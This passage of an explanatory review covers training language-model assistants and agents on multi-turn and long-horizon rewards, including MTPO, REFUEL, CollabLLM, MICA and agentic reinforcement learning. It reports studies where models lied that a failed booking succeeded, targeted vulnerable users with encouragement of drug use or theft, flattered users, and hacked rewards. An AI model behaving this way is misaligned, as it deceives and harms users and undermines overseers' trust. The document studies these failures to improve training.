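Neither measure shows whether anybody benefited. People may want long conversations from an entertainment app, but in the spreadsheet example the wrong guess leads to two more turns of corrections, and a reward for continued conversation would score the guess higher because of them. Somebody whose formula works at once says nothing more, so the same reward would teach the model that the correct formula was a failure.

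Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study other problems with explicit ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct over repeated rounds. In each round, the current model talked to the users, who gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers then used KTO to train the model on those labels. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

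In one setting, the assistant tries to book a trip for the user, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. This earned positive feedback because users gave it before they could find out that the booking had failed. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

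The model could also tell users apart. In therapy-style conversations, the researchers set up only 2% of users to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour such as drug use or theft. The model learned to recognise those users from details in their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Hired raters are harder to exploit this way because a model usually has no information about the particular person who will judge it.

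All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that one of their settings is unrealistic. In it, users ask whether they should try something harmful, and those who do enjoy it and give better ratings in the next turn. The model learned not to mention the risks. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than horizons of one or two. They think better algorithms would change that. Their results show that a model can learn to manipulate users from immediate ratings alone, so a short horizon offers little protection when the rater is easy to please.

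### Slow feedback for a fast policy

The most meaningful signals from users are often the rarest. A tutoring company may collect thousands of thumbs-up ratings for every exam result, and any single response contributes little to that result. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, propose using the frequent and rare signals for different decisions.

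The plentiful, fast feedback trains a family of policies. In one version of the method, the family comes from combining several fast signals in different proportions. A tutoring company could train response policies on

score = w × (thumbs-up) + (1 − w) × (next exercise correct)

for several values of w. Each policy picks the best response for the present turn. A second, slower policy then looks at what is known about a pupil and chooses a value of w for the coming weeks, and the exam results train this choice. If pupils with a high w enjoy their lessons and fail their exams, the slow policy will learn to choose a lower w.

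Another version trains one fast policy and lets the slow policy modify it, for instance by changing how varied a chatbot's responses are. The method can also have more than two levels. A video service could train one policy on clicks to rank its films, a second on weekly visits to adjust the first, and a third on subscription renewals to adjust the second.

The method reduces the need for slow data. Rastogi and colleagues give an example with 50 parameters, of which fast feedback can fit 49 and slow feedback has to fit only the last. In this case, the method needs about 98% less slow data. They also report good results on three recommendation and conversation tasks.

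Both levels are contextual bandits, yet exam results influence every response the tutor writes. Because they influence responses only through w, the company can't use exam results to teach the tutor that a particular question in March was worth asking. The slow policy can also choose only among behaviours that some mixture of fast signals has already produced.

### Selection between training rounds

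A developer can select for later effects without scoring any response by them, by training several models and keeping the one that does best in use. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this kind of selection can produce a model that acts to increase later rewards, even when it is trained with a discount factor of 0, which counts only the immediate reward.

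Krueger and colleagues study algorithms that change their own future inputs. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call the incentive to drive readers away "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. Training with a discount factor of 0 is one way to hide it.

They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round but lowers the next round's score by one point. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. As with the button in *Open Problems with Myopia*, an agent that considers only the present round should take the immediate gain.

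Agents trained with a discount factor of 0 almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to be cooperating scores 0 at the comparison, because its previous move was also cooperative, while defectors score −0.5. The selection step therefore copies the cooperator, even though the learner's own update rule never gave cooperation any credit for later rounds. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, and more frequent comparisons made this more likely.

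Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, even without selection among a population of agents. An agent that rarely changes its behaviour mostly sees cooperation rewarded with 0 and defection with −0.5, so cooperating can look at least as good. Single-turn preference training on a fixed dataset avoids this because the model's habits don't affect which conversations it receives. That protection weakens when a developer trains on new conversations with the deployed model, because the earlier turns in those conversations reflect the model's habits.

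The researchers also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed what readers were interested in. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also made readers' interests shift faster and further. The researchers tried rotating the learners among different copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely solved the problem in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't work in the news simulation.

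A company that tests several versions of an assistant on its users and releases the most popular one is doing this kind of selection by hand. If the company selects for return visits and one version happens to make users more attached to it, the company will release that version, even if every version learned only from single responses. Companies compare far fewer models than population-based training does, and less often, so the selection pressure should be weaker than in these experiments.

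### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users so heavily that the company started to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

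OpenAI then failed to catch the problem when it selected the model for release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in live comparisons seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release evaluations tracked flattery, and it decided to launch because users had responded well. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had compared several candidate updates, and that this one stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

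Anderson and colleagues cite the withdrawal as a sign of the effects of optimising narrowly for short-term approval. The thumbs-up ratings fit that account, but the newspaper reports that the same model also did better on daily return, which is a longer-term measure. Elsewhere in their paper, Anderson and colleagues explain that retention targets reward continued use even when a person would be better off using the product less. The judgment of OpenAI's expert testers, who could not see what users did later, was closer to right than the users' ratings were.

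## Training on whole conversations

If single-turn training makes assistants short-sighted, taking later turns into account when scoring a response should make them better at long conversations. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this since 2024, and most report gains. But assistants struggle in long conversations for more than one reason, and training that scores only the current response can produce some of the same gains.

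### Losing track of the task

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much accuracy models lose when a request arrives in pieces. They took questions from standard tests and split each into several short messages, and a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. One question asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user starts by asking only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and mentions the melting last. An assistant that answers just before that will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

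Across six tasks, including writing Python functions and database queries, 15 models averaged 90% when given the full request at once and 65% when it was split across turns. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them did worse when the request was split. Accuracy fell even in two-turn conversations, so length alone can't be the cause. The scoring also favored the split version, because a model could try an answer at every turn and the conversation ended as soon as one was right.

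Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best attempts at a split question were only slightly worse than its best attempts at the full one, but the gap between its best and worst attempts grew much wider. Laban and Hayashi found that models wrote overlong responses, guessed at missing details, and offered complete solutions too early, then kept relying on them after the user supplied new information.

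We would expect single-turn training to make models answer too early if raters prefer complete answers over clarifying questions. Single-turn training is a weaker explanation for why models stick to an earlier wrong answer. By the last turn, the model has all the information it needs, so correcting the mistake is the best response even if that turn is scored alone.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this clinging in small models, some of them newer than those in the original study. GPT-4o classified the causes of failed conversations, using only problems that the tested model usually solved when it was given all the information at once. Between 70% and 90% of the errors came from the tested model's own earlier responses, which were wrong or misleading. Final answers resembled the previous response about as closely in successful conversations as in failed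 ones, which suggests that the models copied their earlier reasoning without checking it.

The researchers then trained models on only the last response, using conversation histories that had misled them, so no later turn could affect the score. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, ordinary GRPO with a reward for correct answers raised average accuracy from 65.2% to 73.1%. Adding a reward for answers to which the model would have assigned a high probability if it had seen all the information in one message raised accuracy to 78.4%. The training used only maths problems, but accuracy on split programming problems also rose, from 37.0% to 55.2% with both rewards.

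Much of this failing therefore comes from the conversation histories used in training, and a developer can reduce it without lengthening the horizon. The models in both studies are either small or more than a year old, so current assistants may lose much less accuracy than these did.

### Comparing whole conversations

The most direct way to lengthen the horizon is to show a rater two finished conversations and ask which is better. Lang and colleagues developed methods for this, partly because a move that looks bad by itself can be part of a good plan, as when a seller opens with a price that is too high.

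In their main method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the model starts from one opening and holds two complete conversations with a simulated partner. A preference model, trained on raters' choices, estimates the probability that one conversation would beat the other. Each response y to a history x then has the value

Q(x, y) = the expected probability that the resulting conversation beats one the current model holds from the start

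and, leaving out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training aims for

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) × e^(ηQ(x, y))

Here η sets the step size. Because the model competes against itself, its opponent gets stronger as it improves. Lang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, this process converges to a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time, after accounting for the penalty. They also built a more conventional version, which fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to whole conversations and uses that reward model for training.

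In the teaching task used to test the methods, a teacher model explains a topic to a student model without knowing at the start how the student prefers to learn, for example through class discussions rather than lectures. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote the example conversations and supplied the preference judgments. The teachers were small models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

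The comparison included two single-turn baselines that match foresight and hindsight scoring. In the foresight version, an AI rater compared two responses to the same history, with instructions to judge them by their effect on the whole conversation. In the hindsight version, the researchers continued both conversations to the end before the rater compared them.

The conventional version with whole conversations is the closest match to these baselines. It won 60.1% of comparisons against the foresight baseline and 59.2% against the hindsight baseline, while the best version of MTPO won 64.6% and 63.4%. A small model judged these comparisons. When Gemini Ultra judged, the conventional version beat the foresight baseline 54.8% of the time with the smaller teacher and 82.0% with the larger one, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

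The hindsight baseline's loss is surprising because its rater had seen how the conversations ended. Lang and colleagues suggest that its scores went out of date, since they reflected how the original teacher would continue and the teacher changed during training. For example, if the original teacher asks how a student likes to learn and then lectures anyway, the question gets no credit. That score stays fixed, so it is too low once the teacher has learned to use the answer.

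The foresight baseline's loss fits their doubt that instructions can make up for turns the rater hasn't seen. But the rater here was an AI model, and human raters might do better or worse.

### REFUEL: two conversations that split at one turn

Training on whole conversations often requires a second large network to estimate Q. Gao and colleagues avoid this with REFUEL, short for "regressing the relative future". It works as follows:

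1. The current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two different responses, y and y′, to the same history x.
3. It continues each conversation to the end with the simulated user.
4. A reward model scores the two finished conversations, giving R and R′.
5. Training adjusts the model to bring the two sides of this formula as close together as possible:

(1/η) × ( log [π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)] − log [π_new(y′ | x) / π_old(y′ | x)] ) ≈ R − R′

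The formula comes from the same rule as before, in which a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(ηQ). The logarithm of each response's probability therefore changes by ηQ minus a constant that depends only on the history. Subtracting one response's change from the other's cancels the constant and leaves η times the difference in Q. We don't know the difference in Q, but R − R′ equals it on average, and fitting by least squares finds that average.

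In the example of the customer list with ambiguous duplicates, asking leads to a conversation worth 1.3 on average and guessing to one worth 1.1. With η at 10, the formula says how much the model's log-odds of asking should increase, which is 10 × 0.2 = 2. A model that asked half the time would then ask 88% of the time, as it would after ideal training on the full return. A lucky guess may beat a question in any one pair, but the luck averages out over many pairs.

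Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way, with Llama 3.1 70B as the simulated user, in conversations of up to five turns. GPT-4 compared the trained models with the original on 500 test prompts. They tested enough variants to separate the effect of a longer horizon from that of training on the model's own conversations. The table gives win rates averaged over the five turns, using REBEL, the single-turn algorithm that REFUEL extends.

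| | Histories from the dataset | Histories from the model's own conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the last response only | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Training on any response, with credit for later turns | 54.2% | 56.3% |

Each change raises the win rate by two to three points, and making both raises it by roughly the sum. A second round of REFUEL raised the bottom-right figure to 56.6%. With 500 prompts, chance could shift a single win rate by about two points, so no individual comparison is conclusive. But with dataset histories, credit for later turns also helped DPO (51.6% to 52.7%) and RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm (44.3% to 50.2%). The rows also differ slightly in a way other than the horizon, since the methods in the top row never train on a response from the middle of a conversation.

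REFUEL's gains came in later turns, where a longer training horizon should help. Its win rate was slightly below the last-response version's at turn 1, 54.6% against 55.2%, but higher at every later turn. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, which did not get this training, fell from 70.4% at turn 1 to 55.4% at turn 5, when the small REFUEL model reached 59.4%.

A second test suggests that giving a response credit for later turns can do serious harm when the rest of the training setup doesn't suit it. The user's questions came from a dataset in a fixed order, whatever the assistant wrote, so an early response could help later ones only by leaving something useful in the history. On one of the two datasets, credit for later turns raised the win rate from 73.4% to 79.6% when the model trained on its own histories, but cut it from 70.4% to 34.4% when the histories came from the dataset. On the other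 dataset, the effect was small in both cases.

### CollabLLM: simulating the next few turns

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) try to fix passive assistants, which write what the user literally asked for without finding out what the user wants. They blame single-turn rewards, which give a model little incentive to ask questions. For example, if a user wants help with an article about optimism, a passive assistant drafts one immediately, while a more active one asks about the tone first.

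Their method scores each response in hindsight, using simulated futures. A second language model plays the user and has a hidden goal, such as an article it wants to end up with. For each candidate response, the system simulates a few more turns several times over, scores the resulting conversations and takes the average:

score(y | x) = average of (task success + interactivity − length penalty)

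An AI judge rates interactivity, and the length penalty discourages responses that waste the user's time. The researchers then use these scores to train the model with PPO or DPO.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared the result with the original model and with a version prompted to ask questions. The figures below for the trained model are from DPO on newly generated conversations. BLEU measures how closely the finished document matches the user's target text, and interactivity is scored out of 100.

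| | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained with simulated turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when writing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues summarise the improvement in task performance as 18.5%. This is a relative figure, and the gains over the prompted model are between 2 and 4 points. The large jump in interactivity is the least surprising result, because the training rewarded it directly. Prompting alone also helped a fair amount, but the prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

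Neither model in the comparison had received extra training, so the table doesn't show how much the longer horizon contributed. A separate experiment on the document task gives better evidence. The researchers trained with the same combination of task success, efficiency and interactivity, but varied the number of simulated further turns from zero to three. Looking ahead improved all three measures, and looking further ahead generally helped more.

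In a study with 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who wrote documents with the help of anonymous assistants, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. This study is better evidence that looking ahead can help real users than the simulations are.

The benefits didn't extend to every kind of conversation. When Chen and colleagues tested CollabLLM on problems given to the model in pieces, it solved 43.3% of the maths problems, against 44.3% for the model it started from. A model trained with their own method, which trains only the last response, solved 65.4%. The users in this test would have supplied the missing information anyway, so learning to ask for it had little benefit.

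### Long-run value as a single-turn reward

Jiang and colleagues keep the single-turn algorithm but use an estimate of Q, a response's expected return, as the reward. They add up the discounted rewards that followed each response in logged conversations, then train a reward model to predict that total. The training needs no simulated user.

Responses with a higher average Q lead to better whole conversations, so each such update is a "policy improvement" step in policy iteration, a classic reinforcement learning method. Policy iteration alternates between improving the policy and measuring how good the new policy is.

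A variation on the customer list shows why the method has to alternate between collecting conversations and training on them. Suppose the model asks a sensible question about duplicates but makes poor use of the reply, so the second turn scores 0.6 instead of 1.0. The question is then worth 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, while the guess is still worth 1.1. With β at 0.1, the first round of training cuts the share of questions from 50% to 12%. Suppose that round also teaches the model to use the reply properly. In the next batch of conversations, the question is worth 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. If each round's penalty measures distance from the previous round's model, the share of questions returns to 50% after the second round and reaches 88% after the third.

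This recovery depends on the model still asking occasional questions. If the first round had eliminated almost all questions, the next batch would have contained too few to measure their new value. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting some conversations with a more varied model, for instance by randomly changing its tone or response length. But these conversations no longer show what the current model would do, which makes Q harder to estimate.

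They tested the method on six negotiation games, with Qwen2.5 7B playing both sides. Training ran for four rounds of 400 conversations each. They mainly compared the method with GRPO applied to each turn separately with a discount factor of 0. The table gives discounted returns, which are higher for better and faster deals.

| Game | Before training | Discount factor of 0 | Estimated long-run value |
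|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item online | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing terms for a project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The long-run version did clearly better in some games. Each figure after training is an average of only three runs, though, and the job-offer results overlap once we allow for variation between runs. The games give rewards only at the end, so ignoring later turns should hurt more here than in ordinary conversation, where a single response can be useful by itself. Even so, the short-sighted version did about as well as the long-run one at selling items and sharing supplies.

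The models trained on long-run value changed how they negotiated in ways nobody had specified. In several games they asked about the other side's priorities and made a complete offer sooner. In others they conceded on items worth less to them to gain on items worth more. Asking about priorities brings in no money at the time, so it is the kind of behaviour a longer horizon should encourage, and the models learned it from a single-turn algorithm.

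### Which turn deserves the credit?

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which responses contributed to it. If a 20-turn conversation gets a high score despite five clumsy responses, simple methods reinforce all 20. This is especially a problem in emotional support, where conversations are long and people feel better gradually.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, address this by measuring progress at every turn. Their training environment has a simulated user in distress and an AI judge that keeps track of three numbers, one for each kind of empathy the user still needs. One kind is help with understanding the situation, another is emotional validation, and the third is encouragement. All three numbers reach zero when the user has received enough support. If φ_t is the distance from zero after turn t, the reward for that turn is

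r_t = φ_{t−1} − φ_t

With a discount factor of 1, the rewards from turn t to the end of the conversation add up to φ_{t−1} − φ_end, the total progress from that point on. The researchers used 0.95, so later progress counts slightly less.

MICA bases half of each response's credit on its immediate reward and half on its return. The researchers also trained models on each kind of credit separately. They compared all three methods with ordinary GRPO, which adds up the rewards for the conversation and gives every response the same credit. The table shows scores on EMPA, a test in which the model has up to 45 turns to support a simulated user.

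| Credit given to a response | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.3 | 15.7 |
| Same credit for the whole conversation | 33.7 | 28.2 |
| Immediate progress only | 38.5 | 50.8 |
| Progress from this turn to the end | 36.1 | 54.5 |
| Half immediate, half to the end | 41.5 | 58.2 |

With both models, credit for immediate progress did better than one score for the whole conversation, even though it leaves out everything that happens later. Credit for all later progress did better than immediate credit with one model and worse with the other. The mixture of the two did best with both models. The two kinds of credit use different scaling, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the horizon. They still suggest that a longer horizon can do more harm than good if the extra information is too noisy, and that a good measure of immediate progress can make up for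 much of what a short horizon misses.

Giving more weight to long-run credit also made the conversations longer, from an average of 26.9 turns with no long-run credit to 32.3 with only long-run credit. Zhang and colleagues welcome this because support often takes time. But both successful and failed conversations got longer, and a real person in distress might prefer to feel better sooner.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *One Model, All Roles*, where a single model played every participant in a conversation and got its reward at the end. Treating the conversation as one long text made training unstable, so they divided the credit first among the turns and then among the tokens within each turn. GPT-5 rated the resulting model higher in social role-play than one trained on rewards for individual utterances. In one scenario, where its character wanted fried chicken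 and the other character wanted to eat healthily, the model suggested fried chicken that night and promised a trip to a salad bar the next day. However, the comparison model had not learned by talking to itself, so the longer horizon may not explain all of the difference.

### Adding up momentary scores

Training on whole conversations doesn't help if the reward at each turn measures the wrong thing. For example, the counselling experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) used a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between individual replies. During single-turn training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the trained model's results on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end.

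When the researchers let the model write up to four replies to a simulated patient, they credited each reply with the average score across the conversation. The first reply could then earn credit for improving later ones. As before, benchmark scores improved at first and then declined as the reward kept rising.

Each score still predicted which reply a psychologist would prefer at that point in the conversation. Averaging four of these predictions covers more turns, but nobody had judged whether the whole conversation helped the patient. The scores may also be a poor basis for comparing different conversation histories, as with the bonus for a thank-you.

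The way the researchers assigned credit also added noise, because the fourth reply received credit for the score of the first, which it could not have affected.

Another language model read samples of the training conversations and wrote penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. Adding these penalties worked better, and benchmark scores stayed high in both single-turn and multi-turn training. In this case, the quality of the score mattered more than how many turns it covered.

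Models can exploit rewards for entire conversations too. *One Model, All Roles* also reports reward hacking, although its reward was based on the finished conversation as a whole, and the researchers responded by filtering out low-quality turns. *CollabBench* (2026), which trains models to cooperate with partners on shared tasks, combines a reward for completing the whole task efficiently with rewards at each step for communicating well. Rewarding communication alone would encourage empty chatter, so the method also judges the quality of what the model says.

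### Who plays the user?

Nearly all of these experiments use a language model as the user, because asking real people to continue thousands of half-finished conversations would be slow and expensive. A model trained this way learns what works on the simulated user. If that user keeps answering however many questions it gets, the model may learn to ask more than a person would put up with.

Laban and Hayashi argue that their simulation was too easy because the simulated user always supplied enough information by the end and seldom strayed from the subject. They expect real conversations to go worse. They checked several hundred simulated conversations by hand and found that fewer than 2% contained errors that put the assistant at a disadvantage. This check supports their measurements, but it doesn't show that the simulated user behaved like a person.

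Some of the gains remain when a different model simulates the user. Zhang and colleagues trained with Qwen3 235B as the simulated user and tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tried three different models as the judge during training, which changed the average EMPA scores by less than three points. But simulated users may share the same unrealistic habits, so consistent results across them are weaker evidence than Wu and colleagues' study with real people.

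Jiang and colleagues' method could avoid the problem because it learns from logged conversations, which can come from a product's real users. They describe how a company might do this through a series of live tests. But their own experiments used a simulated negotiating partner, so they have yet to show that the method works with people.

### How much developers use it

Researchers who work on conversation-level training still describe it as the exception, including in an October 2026 counselling paper from the healthcare company Sword Health. Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, write that most of the widely used RLHF tools are designed for single-turn objectives. These remarks are about the field in general, and neither paper describes how a company trained a particular general-purpose assistant, so we can't tell from them how much conversation-level training goes into the leading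 assistants or whether its share is growing.

Jiang and colleagues give a practical reason for the slow uptake. After each response, someone or something outside the model has to reply before training can continue. Real software can do this when a model writes code or browses the web. In a conversation, the reply has to come from a person or from a simulation that is difficult to build and check.

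## Training agents on long tasks

When a model uses tools such as a compiler or a search engine, real software supplies the replies. Developers can therefore have the model work through dozens of steps, for example to fix a bug in a large program, and reward it for the final result. This agentic training can reward an early action for something it made possible much later, so the argument about scoring one response at a time doesn't apply to all the reinforcement learning used to train a current assistant.

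Papers on agents often call one exchange with a tool a "turn", but "step" is clearer because no user speaks during the exchange.

### One reward at the end

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, set the problem out formally. The model reads a task, o_0, and writes an output, a_0, such as a search query. The tool returns a result, o_1, the model writes a_1, and so on until a final output, a_T. The full record is a trajectory, τ, and training maximises

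J = E[R(τ)]

Here R(τ) is a single reward that arrives when the task ends, for instance 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Every earlier step earns 0 by itself. But with a discount factor (γ) of 1, the return from every step is R(τ), because that is the only reward still to come. With h_t for everything the model has read and written before step t, the update is

update from step t ∝ ∇ log π(a_t | h_t) × R(τ)

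This is the whole-conversation update with tools in place of the user. The tools' behaviour drops out of the derivative, as the user's did. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, accordingly describes a loss computed only on what the model wrote, not on tool results.

*StraTA* (2026) sets γ to 1 for the same reason: the environment usually gives no reward until the end. A lower γ would leave the early steps of a long task with little credit, as it would the early tokens of a response.

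*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as the dominant algorithms for this training. GRPO's groups now consist of whole attempts at the same task, and attempt i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every step of the attempt then receives the same advantage, A_i. Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a program that crashes, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Four attempts start by reading the error log, and three of those succeed. The other four start by editing the code, and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages sum to 3 − 1 = +2 for the attempts that read the log first and 1 − 3 = −2 for those that edited first. Training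 therefore makes the model more likely to read the log first, even though the reward came many steps later and nobody marked that step as good.

A pointless step in a successful attempt also gets +1, like the wasted tokens in a reasoning trace. Ren and colleagues try to divide the credit more finely. As in PPO, a second network predicts the final reward, here at the start of each step (V_t), and step t gets the credit

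(V_{t+1} − V_t) + λ (V_{t+2} − V_{t+1}) + λ² (V_{t+3} − V_{t+2}) + …

The last term uses the actual reward instead of a prediction. If λ is 1, the predictions in between cancel, and the step gets credit for the final reward minus what the network predicted before the step. If λ is 0, the step gets credit only for the change in the prediction immediately after it. In 2,048 trajectories from one search agent, averaging about eight steps each, differences between steps, rather than within them, accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the predictions.

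### What developers report

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, was using this kind of training by mid-2025. Its *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a web-research agent that averages 23 reasoning steps and more than 200 web addresses per task. The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, and the company attributes almost all of the rise to reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Kuaishou's Kwaipilot Team (2025) made agentic training the last of four stages for its coding model, KAT-Coder.

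General-purpose assistants also get agentic training, along with training for qualities, such as tone, that no program can check. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *GLM-5* each describe such a combination.

| Report | Agent tasks | Training for qualities that no program can check |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | Software problems with unit tests, in a system that can run over 10,000 isolated environments at once | In the same stage, the model compares pairs of its own responses against written criteria |
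| *GLM-5* | Over 10,000 software environments, thousands of command-line tasks, and web searches that take several steps | A later stage combines fixed rules, reward models and AI judges |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Work ranging from single function calls to full software projects | An AI judge with written criteria replaces the usual reward model |

The software tasks in GLM-5 show what a reward for the final result can include. GLM-5 builds these tasks from real bug reports and the repairs that programmers made. The model's own fix must pass the project's tests that failed before the repair, without breaking any that already passed. A model that fixes the bug in step 10 but breaks the login page therefore loses the reward. The tests can't detect a problem that appears only after the user has started using the program.

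GLM-5's agentic stage comes before a general stage that aims at correctness, empathy and good writing, so its long-task training isn't the last thing to shape how it talks. The developers were concerned that each new stage would erode what the model had learned earlier. They added a final stage of distillation, in which the model writes text and earlier versions of it act as teachers. The score for each token is

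log (teacher's probability of the token / model's probability of the token)

Later text doesn't affect this score. The objective in the last stage of training is about as short-sighted as possible, measured in tokens, but it can still pass on far-sighted habits. If a teacher has learned to read the error log first, the model gets a good score for starting to do the same, whether or not the bug is ever fixed. The teacher thus serves as a rater with foresight. DeepSeek-V4 relies on distillation even more heavily. DeepSeek trained specialists in separate domains with GRPO, then used more than ten of them to teach the final model.

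*GLM-5*, *Kimi K2* and *DeepSeek-V4* all come from Chinese developers that release their models' weights, so they are weaker evidence about how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trains its assistants. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* says that automatically checkable rewards are standard across the field, and that reinforcement learning sometimes uses as much computing as pretraining, or more. That computing is used for maths problems and other tasks that a model can finish in a single response, as well as for long tasks.

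### How long a task can be

Developers let agents run for much longer than the 23 steps that Kimi-Researcher averaged. DeepSeek allowed its model up to 500 steps per task when testing it on software problems. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model that had designed a small computer chip in a single 48-hour run without human help. The model also reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours, which the company estimates would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. The abstract of the technical report, also called *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions agentic reinforcement learning on contexts of a million tokens.

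The company chose these examples to show the model at its best, and they don't establish how often it succeeds at tasks of that length. Measuring that requires timing people on many tasks and then finding the task length at which the model succeeds, say, half the time. The model's own running time is a poor substitute for human time. The astrophysics work would have taken a person a week or more, but K3 finished it in a small fraction of the time it spent on the chip.

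### Better at recovering from mistakes

Training on long tasks could make a model better at choosing each step, or better at keeping going when a step goes badly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, mainly with GRPO and 16 attempts per task, and compared each with the same model before this training.

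The four main tasks each had a maximum number of steps. In FrozenLake, the model crosses a map one move at a time, in up to 70 moves. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees which tests fail and tries again, up to ten times. BFCL allows up to 24 calls to software tools, and InterCode-SQL allows up to ten database queries. The prompt included the number of steps left.

The table gives the percentage of tasks the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts, with a quarter of the maximum number of steps and with the full number.

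| Task | Quarter of the steps: before training | After | All steps: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

With all the steps available, training helped on every task. With a quarter of the steps, it made no difference or did slight harm, and on DeepCoder-MT the larger model's score fell from 42.8% to 31.5%. A model can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL problem with its first submission, so the shorter limit hadn't made these tasks impossible.

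Zhu and colleagues then compared single steps. They collected equal numbers of situations from the middle of each model's attempts and had each model propose 16 next steps in every situation. For FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of every move, assuming perfect play afterwards. For DeepCoder-MT, they ran each proposed program and counted the tests it passed. The trained model's proposals were better in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT.

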